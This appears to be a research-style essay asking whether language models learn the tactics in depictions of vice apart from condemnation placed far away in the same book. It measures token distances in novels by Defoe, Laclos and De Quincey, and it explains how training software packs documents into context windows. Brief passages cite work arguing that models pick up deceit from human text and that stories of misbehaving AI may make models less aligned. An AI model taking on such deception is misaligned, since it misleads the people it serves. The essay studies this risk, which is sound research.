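# Distance between depictions of vice and their condemnation in long training documents

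## What the question is and how next-token training works

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, acquire most of their knowledge by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text in huge collections of web pages, articles and books. Many of those books describe wrongdoing in detail in one place and condemn it in another. A novelist may spend a chapter on how a seducer wins a family's trust, then punish him in a duel three hundred pages later. During training, a model processes a limited stretch of text at a time, which can contain the seduction without the duel. The question is whether models therefore learn how to do wrong separately from the judgement that it is wrong.

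### An invented memoir

An invented example is a swindler's 90,000-word memoir. In a 600-word preface, the author warns that the schemes in the book ruined several families and that nobody should admire them. Chapter 5 describes one fraud in 3,000 words. The author picks a retired dentist, sells him a share in a vineyard that does not exist, and pays him a first "dividend" out of another victim's deposit so that he will put in more. The chapter is brisk and rather funny, and it expresses no regret. The author expresses remorse in the last chapter, when visiting the dentist's widow after leaving prison.

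The 3,000 words on the vineyard are a vice passage, meaning text that shows how someone commits a wrong such as fraud, seduction or theft. The preface and last chapter form its evaluative frame, the parts of a document from which readers learn how to judge a vice passage. In other books, the frame may be a punishment in the plot or a narrator's comment in the middle of the scene.

Distance is the number of tokens between a vice passage and the nearest part of its evaluative frame. A token is the unit of text a model processes and predicts. It may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. For example, "jumps" can be split into "jump" and "s". In English, 100 tokens are roughly 75 words, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, but the exact count varies with the model and the language.

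At that rate the memoir runs to about 120,000 tokens and the vice passage to 4,000. If the preface ends 24,000 words before the fraud starts, and the remorse begins 57,000 words after the fraud ends, then the preface is 32,000 tokens away and the remorse 76,000. The distance is 32,000 tokens, because the preface is nearer. This figure doesn't show whether the judgement comes before or after the vice passage, and that order turns out to matter.

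### How a model learns from text

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the previous words by giving each possible word a probability. After "So long and thanks for", the model in the book's example assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", and the rest to other words. The book explains training through a guessing game named after Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. One player guesses a hidden text word by word, and the other supplies the right word after every wrong guess.

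Next-token training adjusts a model to give higher probability to each token of a text, given the tokens before it. Suppose the text contains the sentence "I told the dentist that the bank had already approved the loan." The model receives the words through "already" and assigns a probability to every token that could follow. The training program then computes a loss, a number that grows as the probability of the actual next token, "approved", shrinks. To lower the loss, it changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. For the following token, the program supplies the true text so far and discards the model's guess, a practice that Jurafsky and Martin call teacher forcing. In practice, the program averages the loss over many positions before it changes the weights.

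The model is trained to predict every token in the memoir in this way, including the steps of the fraud and the words of remorse. The training procedure doesn't mark the last chapter as a comment on chapter 5. If the model learns to link the two, it is because the link helps it predict some token.

*Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), a guide for language researchers, explains that once training ends, a model's weights store its knowledge, while the text it is given only guides its responses. Similarly, during training, when the program moves from one stretch of a book to another, the model keeps nothing of the earlier stretch except the small changes it made to the weights.

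### The training window and the direction of reading

The training window is the longest stretch of text the model processes at once during training, and the model cannot attend to anything outside it. *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical treatment of the subject, notes that every production model has such a maximum. Its example is a version of Meta's Llama 2 with a window of 4,096 tokens, though many later models have much longer windows. A 4,096-token window that started at the first line of the vineyard fraud would end almost exactly where the fraud ends.

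Inside the window, the model reads from left to right. In their chapter on the transformer, the network design behind most current models, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) state the rule precisely: at each position the model has access to the current token and the earlier tokens in the window, "but no tokens after". The transformer uses a mechanism called attention, which builds up a representation of each token as a weighted sum over that token and the ones before it, with larger weights for the ones that bear most on it. (Some models, such as BERT, fill in missing words from both sides. The chatbots in general use do not work that way.)

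In the memoir, the preface's warning can inform every prediction the model makes about the fraud in chapter 5, provided the window is long enough to hold both. The remorse comes later, so it cannot inform any of those predictions, even in a window that holds the whole book. With chapter 5 in view, though, the model can better predict what the author will regret. Training on the remorse also changes the model's weights, so it can affect how the model predicts the next fraud it reads.

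### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training and uses general text. Developers take most of this text from the web and add more carefully chosen material such as books, which is how a memoir like this one enters the training data. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of texts. Both stages can use the same method. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, as the same next-token prediction on different data.

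Developers then usually train the model further, to favour some answers over others. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this stage with a user who asks how to embezzle money. One possible answer calls embezzlement a felony and declines to help, the other begins with fake expense reports, and training pushes the model towards the refusal. If a model can give the second answer, it most likely learned it in pretraining, where text like chapter 5 is common. The two claims below differ on whether the model also learned the judgement at that stage.

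### The separation claim and its rival

The separation claim is that models learn the tactics in vice passages largely apart from the distant frames that condemn them. The argument for it is based on how next-token training works. A short context window leaves out the frame. A longer one may include the preface, but it is 32,000 tokens back, and the last few paragraphs are usually a better guide to what the dentist will do next. The remorse comes after chapter 5, so it can't help predict that chapter. On this argument, predicting chapter 5 well requires a good grasp of how the fraud works and very little knowledge of what the author came to think of it.

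The rival claim is that models infer the judgement anyway, either from nearby cues or from the rest of the training text.

Nearby cues are traces of the author's attitude in the vice passage itself. In *The persona selection model*, a February 2026 essay, Anthropic researchers discuss a short story in which Linda asks David for a job reference without knowing that he wants the same job. They argue that to continue such a story, a model has to represent the beliefs and intentions of both characters and of the story's "implicit author". The memoirist had already met the widow when writing chapter 5. If the chapter mentions, without comment, that the dentist had saved for thirty years, a good predictor might infer from that detail what sort of person is telling the story and where it is heading. But nearby cues can also mislead. The jokes in chapter 5 suggest that the author is proud of the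 trick.

The other route is to learn the condemnation from the rest of the training data. Court reports, sermons and consumer warnings condemn fraud, often in the same paragraph that describes it. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, uses the term "out-of-context reasoning" for cases where a model reaches a conclusion by non-trivial reasoning that does not appear in its context window. One form is inferring a pattern that underlies many separate facts from training. A model that can do this with moral judgements would not need the memoirist's remorse to classify the vineyard scheme as fraud. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) argues more broadly that moral distinctions emerge from next-token prediction over web text as a whole. This route presumably works best for wrongs that have a name and are condemned in many texts. It seems weaker for something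 like the slow isolation of a friend, which novelists describe well but few other writers condemn.

Supporters of either claim can accept that models learn, in general, that fraud is wrong. They disagree about whether models connect that general knowledge to a particular tactic, told in a particular way, when the author's own judgment of it is far away in the text. One test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one on the original memoir and one on a copy with the remorse moved into chapter 5. A clear difference in what the models learn about the fraud would support the separation claim, while little or no difference would support the rival claim. Nobody appears to have run that comparison on whole books, so the evidence on both sides is indirect.

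### What "learned apart" can mean

Part of the difficulty is that someone who says a model learned the tactic and the judgement apart may mean any of three things.

- The evaluative frame was absent from the training window when the model trained on the vice passage. This is a fact about the data. Anyone who has the training files and knows where the windows begin and end could settle it for the memoir by counting tokens, without running the model at all.
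- The model does not connect the tactic with the judgement when asked. A tester could describe the vineyard scheme in neutral words and ask whether anything is wrong with it. Asking how the memoir's author came to regard the scheme is a harder test, since the answer depends on this one book.
- The model can produce the tactic from a local prompt with no judgement present. A prompt is the text a user gives a model to continue or answer. Here the tester would supply the first few sentences of chapter 5 and see whether the model carries on with a workable fraud.

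Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. Suppose the token count shows that the preface and the remorse both fell outside the window. The model's answers may still condemn the scheme, because it was trained on thousands of other texts about fraud. A frame inside the window doesn't guarantee a connection either, since the model may have predicted the whole chapter from nearby text without using the preface.

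A model can also learn that a memoir condemns a tactic and still produce that tactic. Even a perfect predictor of the memoir, which had fully learned the preface and the passages of remorse, would continue the opening of chapter 5 with more fraud and no regret, because the real chapter continues that way. The separation claim and its rival both predict this behaviour, so observing it does not help to choose between them.

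Good behaviour is just as hard to interpret. A chatbot may refuse to explain the vineyard scheme because it was later trained on refusals, whatever it learned in pretraining. A correct verdict can also be superficial. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) discuss training Claude on documents about the principles Anthropic wants it to follow, and warn that a model may memorise such a text "without internalizing it". Similarly, a model could repeat the memoirist's regret word for word without the regret affecting anything else it writes.

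### Why the question matters

Models train on a great deal of human writing, which is full of deception. *Interpreting the Learning of Deceit*, a forum post, argues that during pretraining models learn deceit by copying human examples in the text. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) puts forward the related hypothesis that stories and articles depicting AI systems behaving badly may by default make a model less aligned, that is, less inclined to behave as its developers intend. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude most likely picked up its expectations of how AI systems behave from science fiction. Writers of such fiction seldom approve of the murderous computer, but they may express their disapproval by having it destroyed in the final chapter.

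One reply is that condemnation makes this material safe, or at least safer. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a lay summary of the longer essay, contrasts a child who learns to bully with a child who learns to play a bully in a school play. The second child practises the same lines but knows all along that they belong to a play. A child who rehearsed the lines for a year before hearing about the play would be in a different position. If the separation claim is right, a model that trains on chapter 5 is in roughly that position.

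Whether condemnation in human writing makes training on that writing safer thus depends partly on whether the condemnation appears alongside the tactic. Even when it does, a model could learn the warning along with the fraud and still write out the fraud on request. A developer who accepts the rival claim has no reason to alter the memoir on account of distance before training on it. One who accepts the separation claim might repeat the warning at the start of chapter 5 or leave the chapter out. Lengthening the window would help less, because the context for chapter 5 could then include the preface but not the remorse, which comes later.

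## Where books place condemnation: case readings

Some published books are structured like the invented memoir, with a warning at the front, remorse at the back and a long, lively account of wrongdoing in between. Others place the condemnation close to the wrongdoing. Counting the words between wrongdoing and condemnation should distinguish the two kinds of book, but the count depends heavily on what the person counting accepts as condemnation.

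### One theft, several distances

In Defoe's 1722 novel *The Fortunes and Misfortunes of the Famous Moll Flanders*, an old woman tells the story of her life, including twelve years as a thief. Defoe promises in the preface to condemn every bad thing the book mentions "even in the relation", meaning in the telling itself.

Moll's second theft is a good test of that promise. She meets a small child walking home alone from dancing school, leads her into an alley and takes her gold necklace. The episode takes fewer than 300 words.

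One way to estimate how far away the judgement is is to count the characters between two passages in the Project Gutenberg text and divide by the average number of characters per word. Wolfram Research's *Moll Flanders* (2016), a plain-text copy of the novel, has 138,072 words and 707,010 characters, so the average is 5.12. Words then convert to tokens at the rate used for the memoir, 100 tokens per 75 words. The results are approximate, and eighteenth-century spelling probably makes the true token counts slightly higher.

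By this method, Defoe's remark in the preface on the necklace theft is about 76,000 words, or 101,000 tokens, from the theft itself. It is an odd sort of condemnation, because Defoe criticises the mother for her vanity and calls the theft "a good memento" for people who dress their children too finely.

Some words of blame come much nearer to the theft. About 60 words before Moll meets the child, she speaks of a "wicked impulse", and during the theft she likens what prompted her to "a true devil". But here she is blaming the devil. Afterwards she excuses herself, saying that she did the child no harm and gave the parents "a just reproof for their negligence". She first openly judges herself some 3,200 words later, when she admits she has become "a complete thief", hardened beyond conscience.

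She arrives in Newgate, the London prison, about 32,000 words after she steals the necklace. At first she regrets only being caught, and she knows it. She says she was a penitent "not that I had sinned, but that I was to suffer". She feels real repentance about 38,000 words after the theft, when a minister visits her while she is under sentence of death.

The distance for this theft is therefore 80 tokens if the remark about the wicked impulse counts as condemnation, 4,300 if Moll must judge herself, and 51,000 if she must be sorry.

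The late repentance is also very general. In Newgate, Moll sums up her past in a list that includes "lying, theft", and Defoe doesn't return to the child or the necklace. Even in a training window long enough to hold both scenes, little would connect the repentance to this particular act. Defoe mentions the act in the preface, but draws the wrong lesson from it.

The distance varies for other thefts in the book. After her first, a bundle from an apothecary's shop, Moll is horrified at once and torments herself for days thinking that the owner may be a poor widow. Within a few pages she is picking up stolen silk and makes "no scruple" about keeping it. When she brings home a silver tankard, the pawnbroker she confides in says she wishes Moll could find such a bargain every week. The same admission that she is a complete thief comes about 115 words after she steals a watch outside a church.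 The remorse close to the crimes is strongest at the start and fades as she gets used to stealing. A passage from the middle of her career, when she is most skilled, probably has the least condemnation near it.

### Novels and memoirs with the judgement at the ends

*Dangerous Connections*, an 1812 English text of Laclos's *Les Liaisons dangereuses* (1782), consists entirely of letters, so no narrator comments on them. In Letter 81, the Marchioness de Merteuil proudly and without regret tells Valmont, her partner in seduction and intrigue, how she taught herself to hide her feelings and protect her reputation.

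The supposed compiler of the letters argues in the preface, about 61,000 words (81,000 tokens) before Letter 81, that the book serves morality by exposing how wicked people seduce innocent ones. In Letter 169, about 70,000 words (93,000 tokens) after Letter 81, the Chevalier Danceny blames Merteuil for the duel in which he killed Valmont. Both distances are upper limits, because any passing criticism of Merteuil in the letters between would shorten them. They also rest on a rougher estimate of word length than the figures for Defoe.

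Her ruin then comes quickly. A theatre crowd hisses her, smallpox disfigures her, and she loses a lawsuit and flees with the family diamonds.

In Letter 81, Merteuil says that she read the strictest moralists to find out "what was required of us", so that she would know which character to assume. She has learned thoroughly what they condemn and uses that knowledge to deceive people. A model can similarly learn that a book condemns a tactic and still use the tactic.

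The novel's first readers argued about whether its moral worked. The 1812 edition reprints a critic's complaint that "young men will find in this novel easy means of seduction", along with a defender's reply. The defender agrees that a novelist must not leave vice unpunished. But he thinks a single letter, in which the elderly Madame de Rosemonde consoles one of Valmont's victims, is enough to counterbalance the impression that Valmont and Merteuil make. That letter is number 130, well after Letter 81. The defender assumes that readers will finish the book and consider its parts together.

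De Quincey's *Confessions of an English Opium-Eater* (1821) puts a chapter on the pleasures of opium before the account of its pains. De Quincey mostly wrongs himself, and he does so legally, buying his first dose from an ordinary druggist. He describes the effect as the secret of happiness, which could be bought for a penny. He has already told the reader, in the opening address about 15,000 words earlier, "Guilt, therefore, I do not acknowledge".

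In *Confessions of an English Opium-Eater*, De Quincey follows his first dose almost at once with a mild warning that "nobody will laugh long who deals much with opium". About 3,600 words later he mentions the "heavy price" he paid in later years, but soon afterwards he praises opium for holding the keys of Paradise. He states the moral about 17,000 words after the dose, saying that the book has done enough if it teaches the opium-eater to "fear and tremble". The whole book has 39,062 words according to Distant Reader, a text-analysis project. That is about 52,000 tokens, compared with about 184,000 tokens for *Moll Flanders*.

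| Vice passage | Part of the frame | Position | Words away | Tokens away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defoe: the necklace | Remark in the preface | Before | 76,000 | 101,000 |
| | "Wicked impulse" | Before | 60 | 80 |
| | Moll calls herself a complete thief | After | 3,200 | 4,300 |
| | Arrival in Newgate | After | 32,000 | 43,000 |
| | First real repentance | After | 38,000 | 51,000 |
| Defoe: the watch | Moll calls herself a complete thief | After | 115 | 150 |
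| Laclos: Letter 81 | Preface on moral usefulness | Before | up to 61,000 | up to 81,000 |
| | Danceny blames Merteuil | After | up to 70,000 | up to 93,000 |
| De Quincey: the first dose | Opening address, denying guilt | Before | 15,000 | 20,000 |
| | Mild warning | After | 20 | 27 |
| | "Heavy price" | After | 3,600 | 4,800 |
| | Stated moral | After | 17,000 | 23,000 |

Most judgements close to a vice passage are weak, and most strong ones are far away, as the separation claim requires. The watch theft is an exception, but even there the judgement comes after the theft, so it can't help a model predict the theft.

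### Condemnation woven through the story

Some books keep the judgement close to the crime. In *The Newgate Calendar*, a popular series of collections of criminal lives, a typical entry opens with a heading that gives the criminal's name and crime, and often the date and place of the execution. The story usually ends at the gallows. Many of the shorter entries run to fewer than 1,000 words, so the hanging comes within about 1,300 tokens of the crime. A 4,096-token window could hold a whole entry of up to 3,000 words.

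The heading matters more than the hanging for a model that processes text from left to right, because it comes before everything the criminal does. Defoe similarly announces on his title page that Moll "dies a Penitent", but that page is more than 100,000 tokens before most of the thefts.

Mateo Alemán's *Guzmán de Alfarache*, a Spanish novel published in two parts in 1599 and 1604, is a longer example. Its narrator is a convict in the galleys who looks back on a career of theft and fraud. He keeps interrupting his story with reflections, often long and sermon-like, on honour, justice, charity and his own sins. A reader who opens the book at random has a good chance of landing on or near one of these reflections.

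Not every trick comes with its own condemnation. Many of Guzmán's digressions attack society at large, and critics have long disagreed about whether his conversion is sincere. But the constant commentary gives a model many more examples of theft and judgement together than a single chapter of remorse at the end would.

Moll also narrates in hindsight, and she sometimes interrupts the story to comment on what she did. After the watch theft, she recalls a moment when she had enough money to stop, and calls it "the happy minute" she let pass. When the courts condemn her partners, she laments that she didn't take warning. Each remark comes between two crimes, so it is already in the text when a model reaches the later theft.

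### Frames lost between editions

The distance between vice and its condemnation also depends on which edition of a book is in the training data. The French novelist Alain-René Lesage published his own version of *Guzmán* in 1732. He kept the adventures but advertised on the title page that he had purged the book of superfluous moralising (*purgée des moralités superflues*). John Henry Brady translated Lesage's version into English in the nineteenth century, so an English reader could read about Guzmán's tricks with much of Alemán's commentary removed. Distances measured in that translation would not describe Alemán's original.

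The 1962 British edition of Anthony Burgess's *A Clockwork Orange* has 21 chapters. In the last one, Alex, the violent teenage narrator, grows bored with violence and starts to think about having a wife and a son. The American publisher, W. W. Norton, left that chapter out until 1986, and Stanley Kubrick's 1971 film also ends without it. Burgess later wrote that Norton had insisted on the cut, but his editor there, Eric Swenson, remembered Burgess agreeing to it willingly.

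The American text lost little outright condemnation by omitting chapter 21, because Alex doesn't really condemn his crimes there. He outgrows them, and he expects his son to commit similar ones. Still, the shorter version ends with Alex looking forward to more violence, and its plot would give a model trained only on that text no sign that he ever stops.

Serial publication can also separate a frame from the text it frames. De Quincey's *Confessions* first appeared in the *London Magazine* in two parts, with the opening address in the September 1821 issue and both the first dose and the moral in October's. In December 1822, the magazine printed an appendix in which De Quincey admitted that he had left readers with the false impression that he had "wholly renounced" opium. A copy of the 1821 text without the appendix includes the line "I triumphed" but not this correction.

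By contrast, the 1812 edition of Laclos added a frame. Before the story starts, it reprints a complaint by a critic who condemns Merteuil by name and compares her to Medea and Messalina. This is the nearest condemnation of her before Letter 81 in this edition, slightly nearer than the preface, but it isn't part of the novel. Preparing text for training can remove such additions as well as the author's own prefaces and notes.

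### Punishment without comment, and prefaces that mislead

Most of the frames so far have been explicit statements that something was wrong. Writers often leave the statement out and let the plot punish the character instead. Moll's teacher in crime, who helped her steal the watch, is hanged within about 1,000 words of that theft. Defoe reports the execution in half a sentence, and Moll responds with fear for herself. The punishment comes very soon after the crime in the text, but the reader has to supply the judgement and could just as well conclude that the teacher was careless.

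Punishment in the plot is also an ambiguous form of condemnation. Moll is imprisoned in Newgate and transported to Virginia for her thefts, but according to the title page she also "at last grew Rich". In Laclos, Merteuil's smallpox has no connection with what she did. It counts as a punishment only because Madame de Volanges, who writes about it, sees "the hand of Providence punishing the wicked" in these events.

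Some prefaces, by contrast, contain plenty of moral language that the author doesn't quite mean. Vladimir Nabokov's *Lolita* (1955), in which Humbert Humbert describes his abuse of a young girl, opens with a foreword by John Ray, a fictional psychologist who recommends the book as a warning to parents, social workers and teachers. In an afterword included in most later editions, Nabokov wrote that the novel has "no moral in tow". A program that searched for words of condemnation would mistake Ray's foreword for the frame and report a judgement at the front of the book.

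It would probably miss a more serious one on the same pages. Ray mentions in passing that a Mrs. Richard F. Schiller has died in childbirth. The reader learns only late in the novel that this is the girl's married name. Her death strongly affects how one reads everything Humbert says, but Ray's mention of it contains no moral words, and a reader must remember the name across most of the book to connect it to the story. Humbert does condemn himself openly near the end, when he says he would have given himself at least thirty-five years in prison.

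Laclos and Defoe also give the reader reasons to doubt their prefaces. In a notice before the preface, Laclos's supposed editor argues that the letters must be invented, since nobody so corrupt could exist in an age of philosophy. The joke makes it harder to believe the preface's claim that the letters are morally useful. Defoe promises in his preface that vice will be condemned throughout the book, but then mentions that in old age Moll "was not so extraordinary a penitent as she was at first".

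The table's figures for prefaces may therefore overstate how well the books condemn the vice they depict. A preface that is partly ironic and 81,000 tokens from the depiction gives a model little help in judging it, even when the context window includes both.

### How typical these books are

Nobody appears to have studied where moral judgements appear across a large sample of novels, memoirs or true crime. The nearest corpus study covers much shorter texts. *The Moralization Corpus* (Becker, Sommer and colleagues, 2025) collects German passages that contain words such as "freedom", "fairness" or "guilt". Trained annotators labelled the passages for moralizations, defined as appeals to moral values in support of a demand. Moralizations overlap with narrators' verdicts on characters but are not the same thing.

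The 11,503 passages average 83 tokens and come from letters to the editor, interviews, parliamentary debates, opinion pieces, court reports, Wikipedia discussions and non-fiction books. None are fiction. Excerpts this short also can't show how far a judgement is from the act it concerns, because in most of the cases above the two would be in different excerpts.

The study is still useful for measuring distance on a large scale, because it shows that moral vocabulary is an unreliable sign of moralizing. In the training portion of the corpus, only 18% of the passages with a moral word were moralizations. The rest used the words neutrally, for example to describe research on child poverty. Moll's excuse after the necklace theft would cause a different error, because she uses moral language, "just reproof", to clear herself.

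Human readers do better than a word list, but they don't always agree. Becker and colleagues had two annotators independently decide whether each passage was a moralization. The annotators' agreement was 0.71 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. This is good for such a task, but the passages were only a few sentences long. For a whole novel, annotators would also have to decide which act a judgement refers to and whether the author means it.

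The books measured here can't stand in for such a study. They are well known partly because of the tension between their lively crimes and their stated morals, so they probably overstate how often crimes and morals are far apart. They are also old and European, and each figure depends on the choice of one passage. Moll's thefts of the watch and the necklace are less than 5,000 tokens apart, but their distances from the same sentence of self-judgement differ by a factor of nearly thirty. Famous books also have an unusual amount of writing about them. A model that never connects Letter 81 with Merteuil's ruin may have trained on dozens of study guides that do, but it is much less likely to have trained on guides to a swindler's forgotten memoir.

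The cases show that a depiction of vice in a real book can be more than 50,000 tokens from its condemnation when the standard is sincere repentance or open blame from another character. They don't show how often a model meets such distances in training. Estimating that would require drawing books at random from an actual training collection, in the editions it contains, and asking several readers to mark the vice passages and the judgements. The readers would need to record weak and strong judgements separately, or the necklace theft would be recorded as 80 tokens from its condemnation.

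## How long documents are cut up for training

Whether a crime and a distant warning about it fall in the same training window depends on how long the windows are and where the developer's software cuts the book.

### From a book to a set of windows

To prepare a document for training, a program first tokenises it, replacing the text with a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A smaller vocabulary makes the sequence longer. The smallest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, has a smaller vocabulary, so at one stage its developers gave it windows of 40,000 tokens instead of 32,000 to hold the same amount of text.

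Documents have to fit a fixed length, because hardware trains a model most efficiently on sequences of equal size. A web page may run to 200 tokens and a novel to 200,000, and padding every short document with blank tokens would waste a lot of computing. *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual solution, "concatenate-then-split". A program joins all the documents end to end, often with a marker after each one, and cuts the resulting stream at equal intervals.

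*TF3-RO-50M* (2026) describes small Romanian models trained on synthetic moral fables. Its formula for preparing the training data joins the tokenised fables end to end and divides the result into consecutive windows of 2,048 tokens, regardless of where each fable begins or ends. A cut can therefore fall between a misdeed and its moral.

Developers usually shuffle the windows before training, so two neighbouring windows from a book may reach the model thousands of steps apart. Freeburg (2026), in *The Announcement Carries the Cue*, counts 283,267 tokens in *Moby-Dick* without its chapter headings, which makes 35 windows at a length of 8,192 tokens.

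The swindler's memoir is 120,000 tokens long and makes 15 pieces. If the first piece starts with the preface, the fifth contains the whole vineyard fraud, and the remorse is split between the last two. With windows of 4,096 tokens, the memoir makes 30 pieces, and the fraud almost fills the ninth.

A window can also hold pieces of unrelated documents. Some developers use masks to block attention between them. Without a mask, the model can draw on the end of a cookery page when it predicts the start of a memoir. The rest of the memoir is outside the window either way. According to Freeburg, Llama 3's developers found that masks made little difference in standard pretraining but mattered for very long windows.

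### Packing that keeps short documents whole

Joining and cutting breaks many documents that would have fitted into one window. Ding and colleagues proposed best-fit packing to prevent this. It first cuts only the documents that are longer than the window. It then sorts all the pieces by length, longest first, and puts each one whole into the window where it leaves the least space.

Their example has a window of 8 tokens and documents of 14, 7, 5, 2 and 3 tokens. Joined end to end, the documents make 31 tokens, and cutting every 8 tokens breaks three of them. Best-fit packing breaks only the 14-token document, into pieces of 8 and 6 tokens. The 8-token piece fills one window, the 7-token document goes in a second, the 6-token piece shares a third with the 2-token document, and the 5-token and 3-token documents share a fourth. Both methods use four windows.

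On a collection of about a billion web documents, the method produced only 0.0024% more windows of 2,048 tokens than joining and cutting did.

Ding and colleagues trained models on text prepared in each way. They trained 13-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, with window lengths of 2,048 and 8,192 tokens, and 7-billion-parameter models on 300 billion tokens of code. Best-fit packing produced relative gains of 4.7% on reading comprehension and 16.8% on tasks that require following the supplied context. It also reduced closed-domain hallucination, where a model contradicts the text in its prompt or adds unsupported claims, by up to 58.3%.

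Ding and colleagues attribute these gains to keeping context that a cut would remove. If a cut separates the line of code that defines a variable from the line that uses it, the model must predict the variable's name without the definition. After many such cases, it may learn to ignore the context even when the answer is there. Something similar could happen with condemnation if a model rarely trains on a fraud and the judgement of it together. Ding and colleagues didn't test this, and most of the web documents in their experiments were shorter than 2,048 tokens.

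Best-fit packing changes much less for a whole novel, because the program still cuts every book longer than the window. With a window of 8,192 tokens, it still cuts the memoir into 15 pieces.

Several developers have adopted the method. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), which describes a coding model, says the method was chosen partly because it avoids "head-side truncation", the loss of a document's opening. But plain joining and cutting is still in use. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes it for fine-tuning with 65,536-token windows. *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language* (2026) warns that the NeMo training framework can also split documents at arbitrary points unless developers first cut their examples to the exact window length.

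### The chance that two passages share a window

Suppose that cuts fall every L tokens and that the first cut is equally likely to fall at any of L positions, which is roughly true for a book somewhere in a long joined stream. If two points in the book are d tokens apart and d is less than L, then d of the L possible positions put a cut between them, so the chance that both are in the same window is 1 − d/L. If d is L or more, at least one cut always falls between them, and the chance is zero.

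| Tokens between the two points | Window of 4,096 | Window of 65,536 | Window of 1,048,576 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 88% | 99.2% | 99.95% |
| 5,000 | 0 | 92.4% | 99.5% |
| 50,000 | 0 | 23.7% | 95.2% |
| 150,000 | 0 | 0 | 85.7% |

In a 4,096-token window, only remarks close to the crime are likely to appear with it. Moll's "wicked impulse" shares a window with the necklace theft 98% of the time, while her later admission that she is a complete thief never does. With 65,536-token windows, the admission appears with the theft 93% of the time and her first real repentance 22% of the time. Short windows therefore tend to leave the theft with only the novel's weaker judgements.

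The formula applies to single points, and the chance is slightly lower for whole passages. For a model to have the memoir's entire preface in context throughout the fraud, one window must hold everything from the first line of the preface to the last line of the fraud. That span is 36,800 tokens, so the chance is 44% with a window of 65,536 tokens.

Best-fit packing changes how likely a preface is to share a window with a later passage, because it cuts each long book from its first token instead of at a random point. The first window always holds the book's first L tokens, so a preface there shares a window with everything else in those tokens and nothing after them. In the memoir, the preface and the fraud therefore always share a window of 65,536 tokens. In the 1812 edition of Laclos, the preface is up to 81,000 tokens before Letter 81, so a window of that size does not hold both, but a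 window of 131,072 tokens does.

Endings don't benefit in this way. The last piece of a book is whatever remains after the full windows, so it can be any length up to L. Across many books of different lengths, the chance that the final line shares a window with a passage d tokens earlier is again about 1 − d/L. Cutting from the start therefore favours prefaces over endings, and because a preface comes before the crime, the model can use it when predicting the crime.

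Overlapping chunks would help whether the framing comes at the start or the end of a document. *PRISM* (2026) describes a version of best-fit packing that can split over-long documents this way. If neighbouring chunks share 5,000 tokens, any two points up to 5,000 tokens apart appear together in at least one chunk.

Some developers also rearrange the text inside a window. In fill-in-the-middle training, the program moves a passage from the middle of a document to the end, so that the model predicts it after processing the text that originally followed it. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), on a leading Chinese family of open-weight models, and *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* both describe using this alongside ordinary prediction. The model can then use remorse expressed late in a document to predict an earlier passage about fraud, but only if both are in the same window.

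### How many tokens models process in long windows

Developers have usually trained on short windows for most of pretraining and lengthened them near the end, because attention over long windows takes more computation. Freeburg calculates that four model families from 2024 and 2025, Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Olmo 3, each processed over 95% of its pretraining tokens in windows of 8,192 tokens or fewer.

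Many models from 2026 follow the same pattern. SK Telecom's *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes training on 7 trillion tokens of general text with a 4,096-token window, then on 1.66 trillion tokens of more selective text. The developers used a further 600 billion tokens to extend the window to 16K and then 32K. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) reports the same 4,096-token window for the first 7.8 trillion tokens of the successor's training.

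Comparable figures are available for four other models in Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), Liu, Ranjan and colleagues' *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), Xpeng's *TuringLLM* (2026), and Xu, Turki and colleagues' *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (2026), which covers a publicly funded Swiss model. The last column of the table shows the tokens in the long-window stages as a share of the total.

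| Model | Source | Earlier stages | Long-window stages | Long-window share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A.X K1 | *A.X K1 Technical Report* | 7 trillion, then 1.66 trillion, at 4,096 | 600 billion, extending to 16K and 32K | 6.5% |
| Solar Open 2 | *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* | 10 trillion, then 1 trillion | 865 billion, extending to 1M | 7.3% |
| Instella-MoE | Liu and colleagues | 7.1 trillion, then 100 billion, at 4,096 | 194 billion, then 20 billion, at 65,536 | 2.9% |
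| Turing-20B-A2B | *TuringLLM* | 6.5 trillion, then twice 1.5 trillion, at 4,096 | 42 billion at 32,768 and 42 billion at 131,072 | 0.9% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | Xu and colleagues | 806 billion, 2.8 trillion and 403 billion at 8,192 | Four steps of 50–63 billion, from 32,768 to 262,144 | 5–6% |

The Apertus row covers only the continued training of an older model, which had already processed 15 trillion tokens in windows of 4,096. Including those tokens lowers the long-window share to a little over 1%.

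DeepSeek-V4 probably breaks the pattern. Its smaller version, Flash, trained on 32 trillion tokens while the window grew from 4K to 16K, 64K and finally 1M. *DeepSeek-V4* doesn't report how many tokens were used at each window length, but it does report when the attention method changed. The developers used ordinary dense attention for the first trillion tokens. They introduced sparse attention, which needs less compute, when the window reached 64K and kept it for the rest of training. If the switch came directly after the first trillion tokens, about 97% of the tokens were in windows of 64K or more.

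Qwen3-Coder-Next is another exception, though it is a specialised coding model. Its developers trained it on trillions of tokens in windows of 262,144 tokens during a middle stage of training.

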